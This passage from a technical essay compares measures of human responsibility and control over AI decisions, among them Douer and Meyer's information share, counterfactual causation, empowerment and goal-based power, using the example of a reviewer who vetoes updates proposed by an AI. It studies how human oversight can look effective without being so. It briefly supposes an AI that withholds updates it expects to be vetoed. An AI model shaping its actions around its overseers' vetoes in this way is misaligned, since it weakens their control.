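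An operator who can stop every attack may therefore have a share close to 0. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading. In coalition logic, however, the same operator can enforce "no attack" every time. The low share means that the operator seldom has reason to depart from the machine's advice, but the operator may still have full authority over each attack.

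They also conclude that in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs can have the same score, because an operator who always decides in time produces the same outputs under both. Douer and Meyer note that this ignores timing.

An operator's absence can raise the measured human share of responsibility. Suppose the machine reports a target half the time, and the operator always follows its advice but is away at random 10% of the time. If the operator is on the loop, attacks go ahead unless vetoed, so the output always matches the machine's classification and the human share is 0. If the operator is in the loop, each attack needs approval, so the absences block a tenth of the attacks the machine recommends and the human share rises to 24%.

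### Inspecting rectangles

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who acted as quality inspectors. Each product appeared as a rectangle. Defective products, 40% of the total, tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of sound products. A red or green square showed the machine's classification, and the student then accepted or rejected the product. The researchers could set each student's sensitivity by changing the overlap. Every student worked with a poor machine and a good one, for 100 trials each.

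In a second experiment, 30 students with low sensitivity used two good machines. One had the same response criterion as an ideal student, and the other had such a cautious criterion that it flagged about 80% of products. The table compares the share that the model predicts for an ideal user, the average share calculated from what students did, and the students' ratings of their own responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

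| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Students' own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.3, overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, but a correlation does not reflect differences in level. Students with low sensitivity had almost four times the predicted share when they used a good machine with matching priorities. Douer and Meyer found that these students overestimated their own ability and gave the machine too little weight.

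An ideal student in this condition overrules the machine on about 1.6% of products. With the thresholds that the students used on average, they would overrule it on about 10%, which is enough to raise the human share from 12% to 47%. They would then be right about 85% of the time, compared with 87% if they simply copied the machine. Their additional share consisted largely of mistakes, so a company shouldn't treat a high human share as evidence of good oversight.

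The students' ratings of their responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares across the conditions. But the ratings depended more on how good the machine seemed than on how much the student had contributed. The participants were mostly engineering undergraduates, and they learned after each trial whether they had been right, feedback that few real operators get.

### Spoiled milk

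*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. Flushing a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and climbing up to check an empty one costs 750 in delays.

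An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. Even if the operator remembers filling the tank recently, the chance that it still contains milk is about 0.2%, because the operator's memory is right only nine times in ten. Flushing then loses about 11 shekels on average, compared with about 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert. An operator who follows it has a share of 0, because the sensor determines everything they do.

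Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five employees. In one, an operator obeys a false alert and ruins about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator they interviewed thought the person in the story had acted mostly correctly, but the shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers gave similar ratings. In another, the operator checks the tank and finds that the alert was right, but three of the five employees still blamed the operator for the delay. They call these ratings anecdotal, but conclude that managers may unfairly blame people who were right to trust a machine.

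That seems fair as a judgement about blame, but pressing the button still passes the but-for test for causation, because the milk would have been saved if the operator hadn't pressed it. The share of 0 describes a policy of always obeying the sensor, not the single press the supervisor was judging.

### From rectangles to language models

Later experiments with AI assistants also asked people about responsibility. In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann had 138 people complete a writing task either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those who used the assistant felt less in control and less responsible, and a weaker sense of owning the text accounted for the drop in responsibility. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions a human overseer could choose from affected how responsible participants judged the overseer and the system to be, but had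 no significant effect on how responsible they judged the developer. Both studies used questionnaires, so they measure perceived responsibility when an AI does part of the work and don't establish whether the entropy ratio would match it.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, did calculate an information-theoretic share for language models, though a different one. They compare how improbable a text y is for the model on its own with how improbable it is given the human's input x:

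human contribution = [I(y) − I(y|x)] / I(y), where I(y) = −log p(y).

If a poem has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ without the human's input and 2⁻⁶⁰ with it, the human has supplied 40 of its 100 bits, or 40%.

Xie and colleagues asked several models to polish a complete human text, or to write a new one from a summary, a title or a subject. As expected, the measured human contribution fell as the human supplied less. They also asked people to judge which of two texts had the larger human contribution, and the measure matched their judgments in 95.93% of 1,500 comparisons. This was a fairly easy test, because they included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

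Their measure counts everything the human's input explains as the human's share, while Douer and Meyer's counts only what the machine leaves unexplained. The two measures therefore give very different results when the human and the machine agree.

### The coin-tosser and the expert

Suppose a reviewer has the final say on every update and decides by tossing a coin. The machine's recommendation provides no information about the result, so the human share is 100%. Suppose instead that an expert studies every update, ignores the machine and always reaches the same conclusion as it does. The recommendation predicts the expert's decision perfectly, so the human share is 0%, the same as for someone who approves every recommendation without reading it.

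The table adds two cases in which the output depends on both parties. The human and the machine each say yes or no independently and with equal probability. Under an AND rule, an update goes out only if both say yes. Under an exclusive-or (XOR) rule, it goes out if exactly one does. The last column gives Xie and colleagues' measure, averaged over the possible outputs.

| Case | Human share | Machine's share | Human contribution (Xie and colleagues) |
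|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides by coin toss | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert always agrees with the machine | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For AND, an update goes out a quarter of the time, so H(Z) is 0.811 bits. If the machine outputs no, no uncertainty about the result remains, and if it outputs yes, 1 bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the human share is 0.5/0.811, or about 0.62. For XOR, knowing the machine's choice doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the result, so the human share is 1, and by symmetry the machine's share is also 1.

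The two shares can therefore add up to anything from 0 to 2. The last column differs because H(Z|Y) equals H(Z) − I(Y;Z), so Douer and Meyer's human share is 1 minus the fraction of H(Z) that the machine's choice explains. When either party's choice would explain the output equally well, the human gets no credit for it under their measure and full credit under Xie and colleagues'.

The problem with the expert affects Douer and Meyer's results. They state that the human share approaches 100% as the human becomes far more sensitive than the machine. Their proof treats such a human's decisions as independent of the machine's classifications, but the two are still correlated because both follow the truth. An example is an inspector who never makes a mistake and never looks at the machine, in a factory where 40% of products are defective.

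| Machine's accuracy | Perfect inspector's share |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 100% |
| 69% | 89% |
| 87% | 56% |
| 100% | 0% |

The inspector makes the same decisions for the same reasons in every row. Only the machine changes, and nobody is paying attention to it.

### Watching and intervening

These results arise because conditional entropy is observational, meaning that we calculate it from how often each combination of machine output and human decision occurs, without intervening to change either. The expert and the person who copies the machine produce identical records, so we cannot distinguish them by any calculation on those records.

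If we measure the human share from observed data, we can also credit the human with accidents. Suppose an AI proposes an update every day, the human always lets it pass, and a faulty server loses 10% of the updates at random. The AI's proposals never vary, so they explain none of the variation in releases, and the human share is 100%, although the human never intervenes. Douer and Meyer exclude such cases by assuming that the system has no internal noise. We could instead count the server among the machine's variables, which would reduce the human share to 0, but we would then have to know about every source of chance in advance.

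Statisticians have met this difficulty when measuring causal strength. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that mutual information and conditional mutual information are unsuitable measures of it in general. *Potential Conditional Mutual Information* (2017) notes that conditional mutual information falls to zero when two inputs nearly coincide, even if one of them has a real effect. It fixes the distribution of the inputs in advance instead of using the observed one. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) considers either a uniform distribution or the one that carries the most information, and empowerment uses the latter.

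If we apply this remedy to the human's decision and set it by coin toss, the share is 100% for both the expert and the copier, because both of their buttons work. To distinguish them, we have to randomise the machine's recommendation. The expert's share is then 100%, because the expert's decisions no longer match the recommendation, while the copier still follows it and has a share of 0%. This experiment would fix the measure for cases where the human and the machine agree, but the coin-tosser would still have a share of 100%. Correcting that would also require comparing the reviewer's decisions with what the reviewer was trying to achieve.

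*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead starts from a causal model. It represents the decision-making system with structural equations and measures how blameworthy an action is relative to an alternative action, taking into account what each party knew.

Douer and Meyer could answer some of these objections by pointing to their assumptions. They assume that the probabilities don't change over time and that a long enough record reveals them (stationarity and ergodicity). For the weapon system, they also assume a rational operator who knows how good the machine is, and such an operator wouldn't toss a coin. But this defends only the predicted share. The measured share is based on what people actually do, so a real reviewer who guesses would get a high share.

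They have a better reply about the expert. Their measure is meant to capture the human's *unique* contribution, and replacing this expert with automatic approval would leave every output unchanged. That helps in deciding where to employ experts, as long as the machine keeps performing as it has. If it starts making mistakes, the expert, unlike the copier, will stop them, but the share doesn't reflect this safeguard.

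Douer and Meyer also assume that the human's and the machine's observations are uncorrelated once we know whether the object is a target. This may hold for a camera and a radar, but probably not for a reviewer and an AI that both read the same code. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this overlap and the mistake of ignoring it, in which people treat an AI's recommendation as independent evidence although it draws on the same facts as their own judgement. People who do this would follow the AI more than they should, and their share would be lower than that of an ideal user with the same information.

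### Judging one past decision

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through unauthorised trading after failing to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose three measures of how much responsibility people bear in such cases. One applies the original ratio to the record of many past decisions. The other two are for a single decision, which has no distribution from which to calculate entropy.

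For a single decision, they compare three sets of probabilities that a rational person could assign to the possible states of the world, using only the machine's information, only their own, or both:

share of information = D(both, machine only) / [D(both, machine only) + D(both, own only)].

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. In one example, a machine reports a signal. The probability that there is one is 72% given the machine's report alone, 1% given the human's observation alone, and 8% given both, which is much closer to the human's estimate. The combined estimate is at a distance of 0.58 from the machine's and 0.16 from the human's, so the human's share of the information is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%.

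The remaining measure is how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew:

reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action) / e^(expected value of the best action).

The human in the example dismisses the report, but there was a signal. Dismissing it had an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for accepting it, so the decision has a reasonableness of 1 despite the bad result. Measuring reasonableness separately from the human's share of the information is better than using a single score, because someone can supply most of the information for a decision and still make it badly.

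The share of information also treats agreement differently from the original ratio. If the human's evidence and the machine's imply the same probability, the human's share of information is 50%, whereas the original ratio gives the expert who always agrees with the machine a share of 0 over the whole record. But the share of information describes what an ideal person would have done with the evidence, so an operator who saw the same evidence and ignored it would also get 79%.

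A more technical problem is that reasonableness depends on the units used to measure gains and losses. In the example, accepting the report has a reasonableness of e⁻¹⁶, or practically 0. In units ten times as large, it is e⁻¹·⁶, or about 0.2. The same action can therefore look indefensible in dollars and merely doubtful in thousands of dollars. An inquiry would have to justify its choice of unit before using the number against anyone.

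## Where counterfactual measures and empowerment disagree

To judge whether a choice made the difference to an outcome, we have to name the outcome, describe what everyone did or would probably do, and compare the choice with an alternative. To calculate empowerment, we only need to know which results each option could produce and how likely they are. We don't need to name an outcome or know what the agent chose. Empowerment is measured in bits and reflects how wide a range of results the agent could select from.

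If an agent has two options, sensitivity and empowerment agree at the extremes for the same yes-or-no outcome. Both are 0 when the choice has no effect on the outcome's probability and 1 when the choice settles the outcome. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) similarly connects the but-for test to strategic choice by encoding causal models as games. It argues that its causal notion of responsibility in those games picks out exactly the but-for causes. The Halpern–Pearl definition also counts other causes, because it lets us hold some variables fixed while testing for dependence.

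### A veto that nobody uses

Suppose the AI proposes an update on 90% of days and the human has never vetoed one. Whenever a proposal is waiting, the human can still choose between a release and no release, so their empowerment is 1 bit. But the human share defined by Douer and Meyer is 0, because the AI's proposals completely determine which days have a release. (If the AI proposed an update every day, there would be no uncertainty to divide, and the share would be 0 divided by 0.)

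The but-for test agrees with empowerment here. A veto by the human would have stopped each release, so the human's degree of responsibility for each one is 1. Only the information share differs, because the human's behaviour never varied.

All these measures miss a veto that works as a threat. If the AI withholds updates that it expects the human to veto, the human influences which updates go out without vetoing anything. Setting V to 1 on a particular day wouldn't reveal this influence. We would have to change the human's rule for vetoing and see what the AI then proposed.

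### A backup route

Now suppose that a veto only diverts the update. The main server releases it if the human lets it pass, and a backup server releases it if the human vetoes it. M and B record a release by the main server and the backup:

M = P × (1 − V)

B = P × V

R = 1 if M = 1 or B = 1, and otherwise 0.

Once the AI has proposed an update, the update goes out whatever the human does. The human's empowerment over the release is 0, and so is the total causal effect of a veto.

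Yet if the human lets the update pass, their approval is an actual cause of the release. The backup didn't release anything, so we may hold B at 0. If the human had vetoed the update with B still at 0, neither server would have released it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a version of the bottle example with the same structure, in which Billy throws his rock only if Suzy doesn't throw hers. They count Suzy's throw as a cause by holding fixed that Billy didn't throw.

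The degree of responsibility is 1 under Chockler and Halpern's definition, because we held B at its actual value and changed nothing. Under Chockler's later version, which counts every variable we hold fixed, it is 1/2. We might also object that a veto with an idle backup contradicts the way the backup works. If we rule out that combination, the approval isn't a cause and its degree is 0. Adding a variable for whether the backup is switched on raises the degree to 1/2, because one change, switching it off, would make the human's choice pivotal.

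*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) discusses a similar example, in which someone flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again, so the train arrives either way. If the model has a variable for whether the train used each track, flipping the switch is a cause of the arrival, because the train wouldn't have arrived if nobody had flipped the switch and we had kept the left track empty. If the variables represent only whether each track is blocked, and neither track is, holding those variables at their actual values doesn't show this dependence.

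It seems natural to say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but odd to say that flipping the switch made the train arrive. The human's approval is more like the switch, because it only determines the route. If the human can see which server released the update, there are two distinguishable results and their empowerment is 1 bit, but that bit measures power over the route, not over whether the update is released.

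The degree of responsibility can also differ between humans who are equally powerless. Suppose the backup releases every proposed update at the same time as the main server, without waiting for a veto. The human still can't stop any release, but B is now 1, so holding it at its actual value no longer makes the release depend on the human. We have to change B to 0, which lowers the degree from 1 to 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's definition.

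### Frankfurt's cases

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be morally responsible for something they couldn't have avoided. Beckers analyses an example in which Jones poisons Smith, who dies. Jones doesn't know that Black is watching. If Jones hadn't used the poison, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. Black never fails, so Smith would have died in any case.

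Beckers writes the example as three equations. Smith dies if Jones poisons or shoots him, Jones shoots only if Black manipulates him, and Black manipulates Jones only if Jones doesn't use the poison. These equations have the same form as those for the backup route. Black did not intervene, and if we hold that fact fixed, Smith would have survived without the poison, so the poisoning is a cause of his death.

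Jones's empowerment over Smith's death is 0. If responsibility required empowerment, Black's presence would excuse Jones, although Jones knew nothing about it and Black did nothing. That is hard to accept, so empowerment can't be a general condition for responsibility.

In most of Frankfurt's cases, the hidden observer would make the person perform the same action rather than a different one with the same result. Beckers argues that both kinds of case have the same causal structure. When the observer would force the same action, the person can't avoid it, so they lack empowerment even over what they do.

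### A veto that works three times in four

Suppose the veto button is unreliable, so a veto stops an update only 75% of the time, and an update always goes out if the human doesn't veto it. A veto then lowers the chance of release from 1 to 0.25, so the outcome's sensitivity to the human's choice is 0.75.

To calculate empowerment, suppose the human vetoes with probability q. The update then stays unreleased with probability 0.75q. Let h(x) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The uncertainty about the release is h(0.75q). If we learn that the human vetoed, h(0.25) = 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, and if we learn that they didn't, none does. The mutual information is therefore

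I(V; R) = h(0.75q) − 0.81q.

It is largest when q is about 0.43, which gives an empowerment of about 0.56 bits.

Two buttons can have the same sensitivity but different empowerment, so the measures aren't just different scales for the same quantity. Suppose another button does the opposite of what the human chooses one time in eight, whether they veto or approve. A veto lowers the chance of a release from 0.875 to 0.125, so the sensitivity is again 0.75. But empowerment is only 0.46 bits, because neither choice has a certain result.

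| Button | Vetoed updates stopped | Approved updates released | Sensitivity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto works 75% of the time | 75% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.56 bits |
| Either choice fails one time in eight | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.46 bits |
| Veto works 70% of the time | 70% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.50 bits |

The last two rows show that the measures can rank two buttons in opposite orders. A company worried about harmful updates should prefer the button that fails one time in eight, because it stops 87.5% of vetoed updates instead of 70%. Empowerment is higher for the 70% button because an update that isn't released must have been vetoed. That certainty is useful for sending a message but doesn't help to stop an update.

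The result of the but-for test can change from day to day. When the human lets an update pass, the release depends on their choice if the button works that day, but not if it is broken. In a model with a variable for whether the button works, the degree of responsibility is 1 on days when it works and 1/2 on days when it doesn't.

### A thousand settings

Suppose the human has no veto but can choose among 1,000 colour schemes for the screen that lists the AI's updates. Each scheme is a distinguishable result, so the human's empowerment is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. That is about ten times the empowerment of someone with a perfect veto, yet the choice of scheme doesn't affect whether an update goes out.

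If the human has a veto as well as the 1,000 schemes, there are 2,000 combinations, or about 11 bits of empowerment. An AI designed to maximise the human's empowerment could replace the veto with another 1,000 schemes without changing that total.

We can avoid this by calculating empowerment over the release alone, which gives 0 bits. But then we have to name an outcome first, as we do for a counterfactual measure. As we include more of the world in the result, trivial differences can increasingly outweigh important ones.

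### The cases compared

The table below includes these cases and four earlier ones. In the rows about releases, the AI has made a proposal and the update has gone out. The inverting AI does the opposite of what its user asks. The person at the lock has typed a wrong code. The enforcement column follows ATL, so it ignores whether the person knows which action would work. The information shares cover many days, and the human with the unreliable veto uses it on 3% of them.

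| Case | But-for dependence | Degree of responsibility | Results the human can enforce | Information share | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused veto | Yes | 1 | Both | 0 | 1 bit |
| Backup route | No | 1 or 1/2 | Only a release | 0 | 0 bits |
| Veto that works 75% of the time | If the button works | 1 or 1/2 | Only a release | About 0.26 | 0.56 bits |
| 1,000 trivial settings | No | 0 | Only a release | 0 | About 10 bits |
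| Inverting AI | Yes | 1 | Both | 0 | 1 bit |
| Lock with an unknown code | Yes | 1 | Both | 1, for random guesses | 1 bit with the code, 0 without it |
| Coin-tosser | Yes | 1 | Both | 1 | 1 bit |
| Expert who agrees with the machine | Yes | 1 | Both | 0 | 1 bit |

But-for dependence, enforcement and empowerment agree more often than we might expect from their definitions. If we calculate empowerment over the release alone, the trivial settings no longer make them disagree. The backup route is the main case where the degree of responsibility is high even though the human can't change the outcome.

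The unused veto, the coin-tosser and the agreeing expert have the same entries in every column except the information share, which is highest for the coin-tosser. The share for the inverting AI is 0 because the AI's final action settles the result, but it would also be 0 if the AI obeyed. So none of the five measures separates people who can get what they want from people who merely affect the result.

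### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to repair empowerment by counting attainable goals instead. In the version in their 2026 paper, the capability to attain a goal g from a state s is

C(g, s) = 1 if g already holds in s, and otherwise γ × the expected value of C(g, s′).

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so a goal that takes longer to reach counts for less. If the process ends before the person attains the goal, C is 0. The result is a discounted probability of attaining the goal, given how the person would act if they had it. The person's power is then

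power = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. If someone can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining any of them, their power is log₂ k, the same as their empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from several axioms. The logarithm follows from the requirement that power add up across independent situations. The exponent ζ reflects a preference for reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain results, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two results of its own. Both have an empowerment of 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, the first person's power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The second can attain each of four goals with probability 1/2, so their power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0.

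Their Proposition 3 relates the two measures in a single round where every possible result is a goal. If ζ = 1 and the person always takes the action most likely to attain their goal, power is at least as large as empowerment. For the veto that works 75% of the time, power is log₂(1 + 0.75) = 0.81 bits, compared with an empowerment of 0.56. For larger values of ζ, power is at least as large as a version of empowerment with a penalty for unpredictable results:

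max over p(a) of [I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) × H(S|A)].

With ζ = 2, the same veto gives the person a power of 0.64 bits and a penalised empowerment of 0.29. The measures differ because empowerment depends on how well an observer could work out the person's action from the result, while power depends on how often the person gets what they want. Heitzig and Potham add that the action probabilities that maximise empowerment have no practical use for the person. In this example, the person would have to veto 43% of updates at random to reach 0.56 bits.

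### People who make mistakes

The inequality in Proposition 3 can fail if the person doesn't always choose the best action for their goal. The 2025 paper models people as acting partly out of habit and partly by choosing better actions more often than worse ones. Suppose a reviewer with a perfect veto approves updates out of habit half the time and otherwise does what they want. They always get an update released when they want it, but they block an unwanted one only half the time. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(1 + 0.25) = 0.32 bits, while their empowerment is still 1 bit.

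If we assume that all the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts wanted to stop the dangerous command, their 13.6% refusal rate gave them about 0.03 bits of power over it (log₂(1 + 0.136²)).

Mistakes also change which designs give people more power. According to Heitzig and Potham, an AI that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a person who wants the AI to do either A or B gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI acts only if the person gives the same answer every time it asks, and otherwise starts again.

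| Times the AI asks | Chance of attaining the goal, discounted | Power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| Twice | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| Three times | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |

Asking twice is best here, because the delay from a third question would outweigh the errors it prevents. But this calculation is based on the assumption that each mistake is independent. Someone who approves out of habit may well do so again when the AI asks for confirmation, so the second question would prevent few errors.

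A longer menu can also reduce power. In Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 7, a person who faces k options chooses the one they want with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where β measures how reliably they choose. If β = 3, they pick the right option 95% of the time from two, 53% from 19, and 2% from 1,000. With ζ = 2, their power is 0.86 bits with two options, reaches its maximum of 2.40 bits with 19, and falls to −1.36 bits with 1,000. For this person, the 1,000 colour schemes are worse than a choice between two. The penalty comes from the difficulty of finding the right scheme, though, and not from its being trivial. Somebody who could always find the scheme they wanted would still get about 10 bits.

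### Which cases the repair corrects

The next table shows the goal-based measure with ζ = 2, ignoring discounting. The possible goals are a release and no release, or the corresponding pair in the chatbot and lock cases.

| Case | Chances of attaining the two goals | Empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused veto, human would use it if they wanted to | 1 and 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Unused veto, human approves regardless | 1 and 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
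| Backup route | 1 and 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Veto that works 75% of the time | 1 and 0.75 | 0.56 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 1,000 trivial settings | 1 and 0 | About 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Inverting AI, user doesn't know | 0 and 0 | 1 bit | No finite value |
| Lock, code unknown | 1 and 0.001 | 1 or 0 bits | About 0 bits |
| Coin-tosser | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | −1 bit |
| Expert who agrees with the machine | 1 and 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

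The measure separates the two people with an unused veto, and it gives the expert more power than the coin-tosser. Unlike the expert, someone who copies the machine regardless of what they want would have a power of 0. The coin-tosser's score is negative because chance settles the result whatever the person wants. Heitzig and Potham interpret such a case as one where "nature" is all-powerful. If the result were fixed in advance, the score would be 0.

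The user of the inverting AI attains neither goal, so the sum is 0, and its logarithm has no finite value. The 2026 paper avoids this problem by requiring that every state, including the present one, satisfy some possible goal, which keeps the sum at 1 or more. The table leaves out this requirement, as Heitzig and Potham do when they compare their measure with empowerment. The user's power would rise to 1 bit if the AI told them about the inversion and they acted on that information.

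The correction for the trivial settings is less convincing because it depends on our choice of goals. If we count every colour scheme as a possible goal, power returns to about 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and that people could manipulate the list of goals. One alternative they consider is to make every possible state a goal. This would prevent selective lists, but all 1,000 colour schemes would count again.

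Empowerment needs no correction for the backup route if we want to know what the human can change. The goal-based measure is no better than empowerment if we want to credit the human for approving the update, since both are 0.

### Different questions, or one right answer?

One response to these disagreements is that the measures serve different purposes. People investigating a harmful release need to know whose choices brought it about, while someone designing a system needs to know what its users will be able to change. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish "guidance control", which concerns how a person's action actually came about, from "regulative control", which requires the power to do otherwise. Jones has guidance control when he poisons Smith, but no regulative control over whether Smith dies.

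This view explains Frankfurt's cases well, because a single number can't show both that Jones is responsible for the death and that he couldn't have prevented it. The view also explains why repairing the empowerment measure doesn't make the degree of responsibility redundant.

Neither kind of measure is necessarily sufficient evidence of human oversight. Douer and Meyer describe "double binds", in which an operator has a duty without the authority to carry it out. They also warn that people can become "moral crumple zones", who bear the moral and legal responsibility when a system fails. A reviewer whose vetoes only divert updates to a backup server is in that position. A company could truthfully report that the reviewer's approval was a cause of every release, with a degree of responsibility of 1, even though the reviewer could not have stopped any of them.

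The other response is that only one of these ideas should be called "control". If control over an outcome means being able to determine whether it occurs, the reviewer with the backup server has none, and the degree of responsibility measures something else. Unrestricted empowerment fails too, because a choice of 1,000 colour schemes doesn't help anyone determine whether an update goes out. A measure of control should be tied to a specific outcome, as counterfactual measures are, and based on what the person could bring about, as empowerment is. For oversight, this seems the better account, and the goal-based measure comes closest to it if we limit the goals to the outcome we care about.

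This measure depends on what reviewers would do if they wanted to veto, so a satisfied reviewer who never vetoes can still have 1 bit. The score is lower only for reviewers who would fail to act on their own wishes, such as one who would keep approving out of habit. One might object that this confuses ability with willingness, since the habitual approver could still press the veto button, just as someone who stays on the sofa could go for a run. But it is reasonable to say that people who would fail to act on their own wishes have less control. A record of past approvals doesn't show whether a reviewer was satisfied or would have approved even if they had wanted to veto.

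## Computing these measures for real systems

A log of approvals isn't enough to calculate goal-based power, and most of the other measures also need information that a company may not have.

| Measure | What we need to know |
|---|---|
| What an agent can enforce | Everyone's options and the outcome of every combination |
| Total causal effect | The outcome's probability under each choice, given the others' habits |
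| Degree of responsibility | An equation for every variable, and what actually happened |
| Shapley value | The value of every coalition, and so what everyone outside it would do |
| Information share | A long record of what the machine and the human did |
| Empowerment | The probability of each result under each action |
| Goal-based power | The same, and how the person would act if they had each goal |

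The information share is the only one of these measures that can be computed from a log alone. Because it uses only the log, it can't be used to distinguish an expert from someone who copies the machine.

### How hard is the calculation?

Even with a complete causal model, the degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), can take a long time to compute. To find k by brute force, we try every contingency. With 20 other two-valued variables, we can leave each one alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, contingencies.

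Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, use standard classes of difficulty to work out how far a better method could help. A problem is in NP if we can quickly check a "yes" answer when given the right hint, such as a contingency that works. In the harder class Σ₂ᴾ, even checking the hint is difficult, because we must rule out a huge number of exceptions. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is in the class and is as hard as any other problem there.

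| Problem | Original AC2(b) | Stricter AC2(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Is this event a cause? (two-valued variables) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is this event a cause? (any variables) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Its degree of responsibility (two-valued variables) | FP^NP[log n]-complete | FP^Σ₂ᴾ[log n]-complete |
| Its degree of responsibility (any variables) | FP^Σ₂ᴾ[log n]-complete | FP^Σ₂ᴾ[log n]-complete |

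The stricter condition is harder to check because the outcome must still occur under every partial version of the contingency. A cause may also consist of several events together, in which case we have to show that no smaller group would be enough. This raises the complexity to D₂ᴾ for the yes-or-no question and FP^D₂ᴾ[log n] for the degree of responsibility.

The notation [log n] means that finding the degree takes only a few more questions than finding the yes-or-no answer. The possible degrees are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so we can halve the list each time by asking whether the degree is at least some middle value, which takes about ten questions for a thousand candidates.

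For the Shapley-based measure in stochastic games, Mu and Najib prove that checking a statement about an agent's responsibility is in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. Their algorithm takes each coalition in turn, finds the lowest probability of the outcome that the other agents could achieve, and adds the result to a running total. Each step is fast, but computing one agent's share among 20 takes 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) steps. They haven't shown that the problem is as hard as the hardest in PSPACE, so a faster method may exist.

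These results describe how hard the computation becomes in the worst case as models grow. The release example can be computed almost instantly, and many real incidents involve only a few decisions. For those incidents, the missing information is a bigger obstacle than the computing time.

### Two reviewers with the same record

Suppose an AI attaches a warning to randomly chosen updates. A reviewer vetoes 30% of the updates without a warning and 70% of those with one. An update without a warning goes out and causes an outage. Would the reviewer have vetoed it if the AI had attached a warning?

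Here are two models of the reviewer:

- **Suspicious.** The reviewer's suspicion on a given day is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They veto an update without a warning if their suspicion is above 0.7, and one with a warning if it is above 0.3.
- **Contrary.** On 70% of days the reviewer vetoes exactly the updates that have a warning. On the other 30% they do the opposite.

Both models produce vetoes at the observed rates of 30% without a warning and 70% with one. In the first model, the reviewer's suspicion on the day of the outage must have been below 0.7, and a warning would have led to a veto if that suspicion was above 0.3. The probability that a warning would have led to a veto is therefore 0.4/0.7, or 57%. In the second model, a contrary reviewer would have vetoed the update without a warning, so this can't have been a contrary day, and the probability is 100%.

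A quantity is identifiable if any two models with the same causal graph and the same observed probabilities give it the same value. This one isn't, and an experiment won't determine its value either. If we attach warnings to a random half of next month's updates, we will just see 30% and 70% again, because no reviewer can judge the same update in the same state of mind both with and without a warning. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that agent-specific effects, which measure how much of an action's effect runs through another agent, generally have this problem too.

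Their solution is to assume noise monotonicity. We put each variable's possible values in some order and require that more noise never produces a lower value:

if u₁ < u₂, then f(pa, u₁) ≤ f(pa, u₂).

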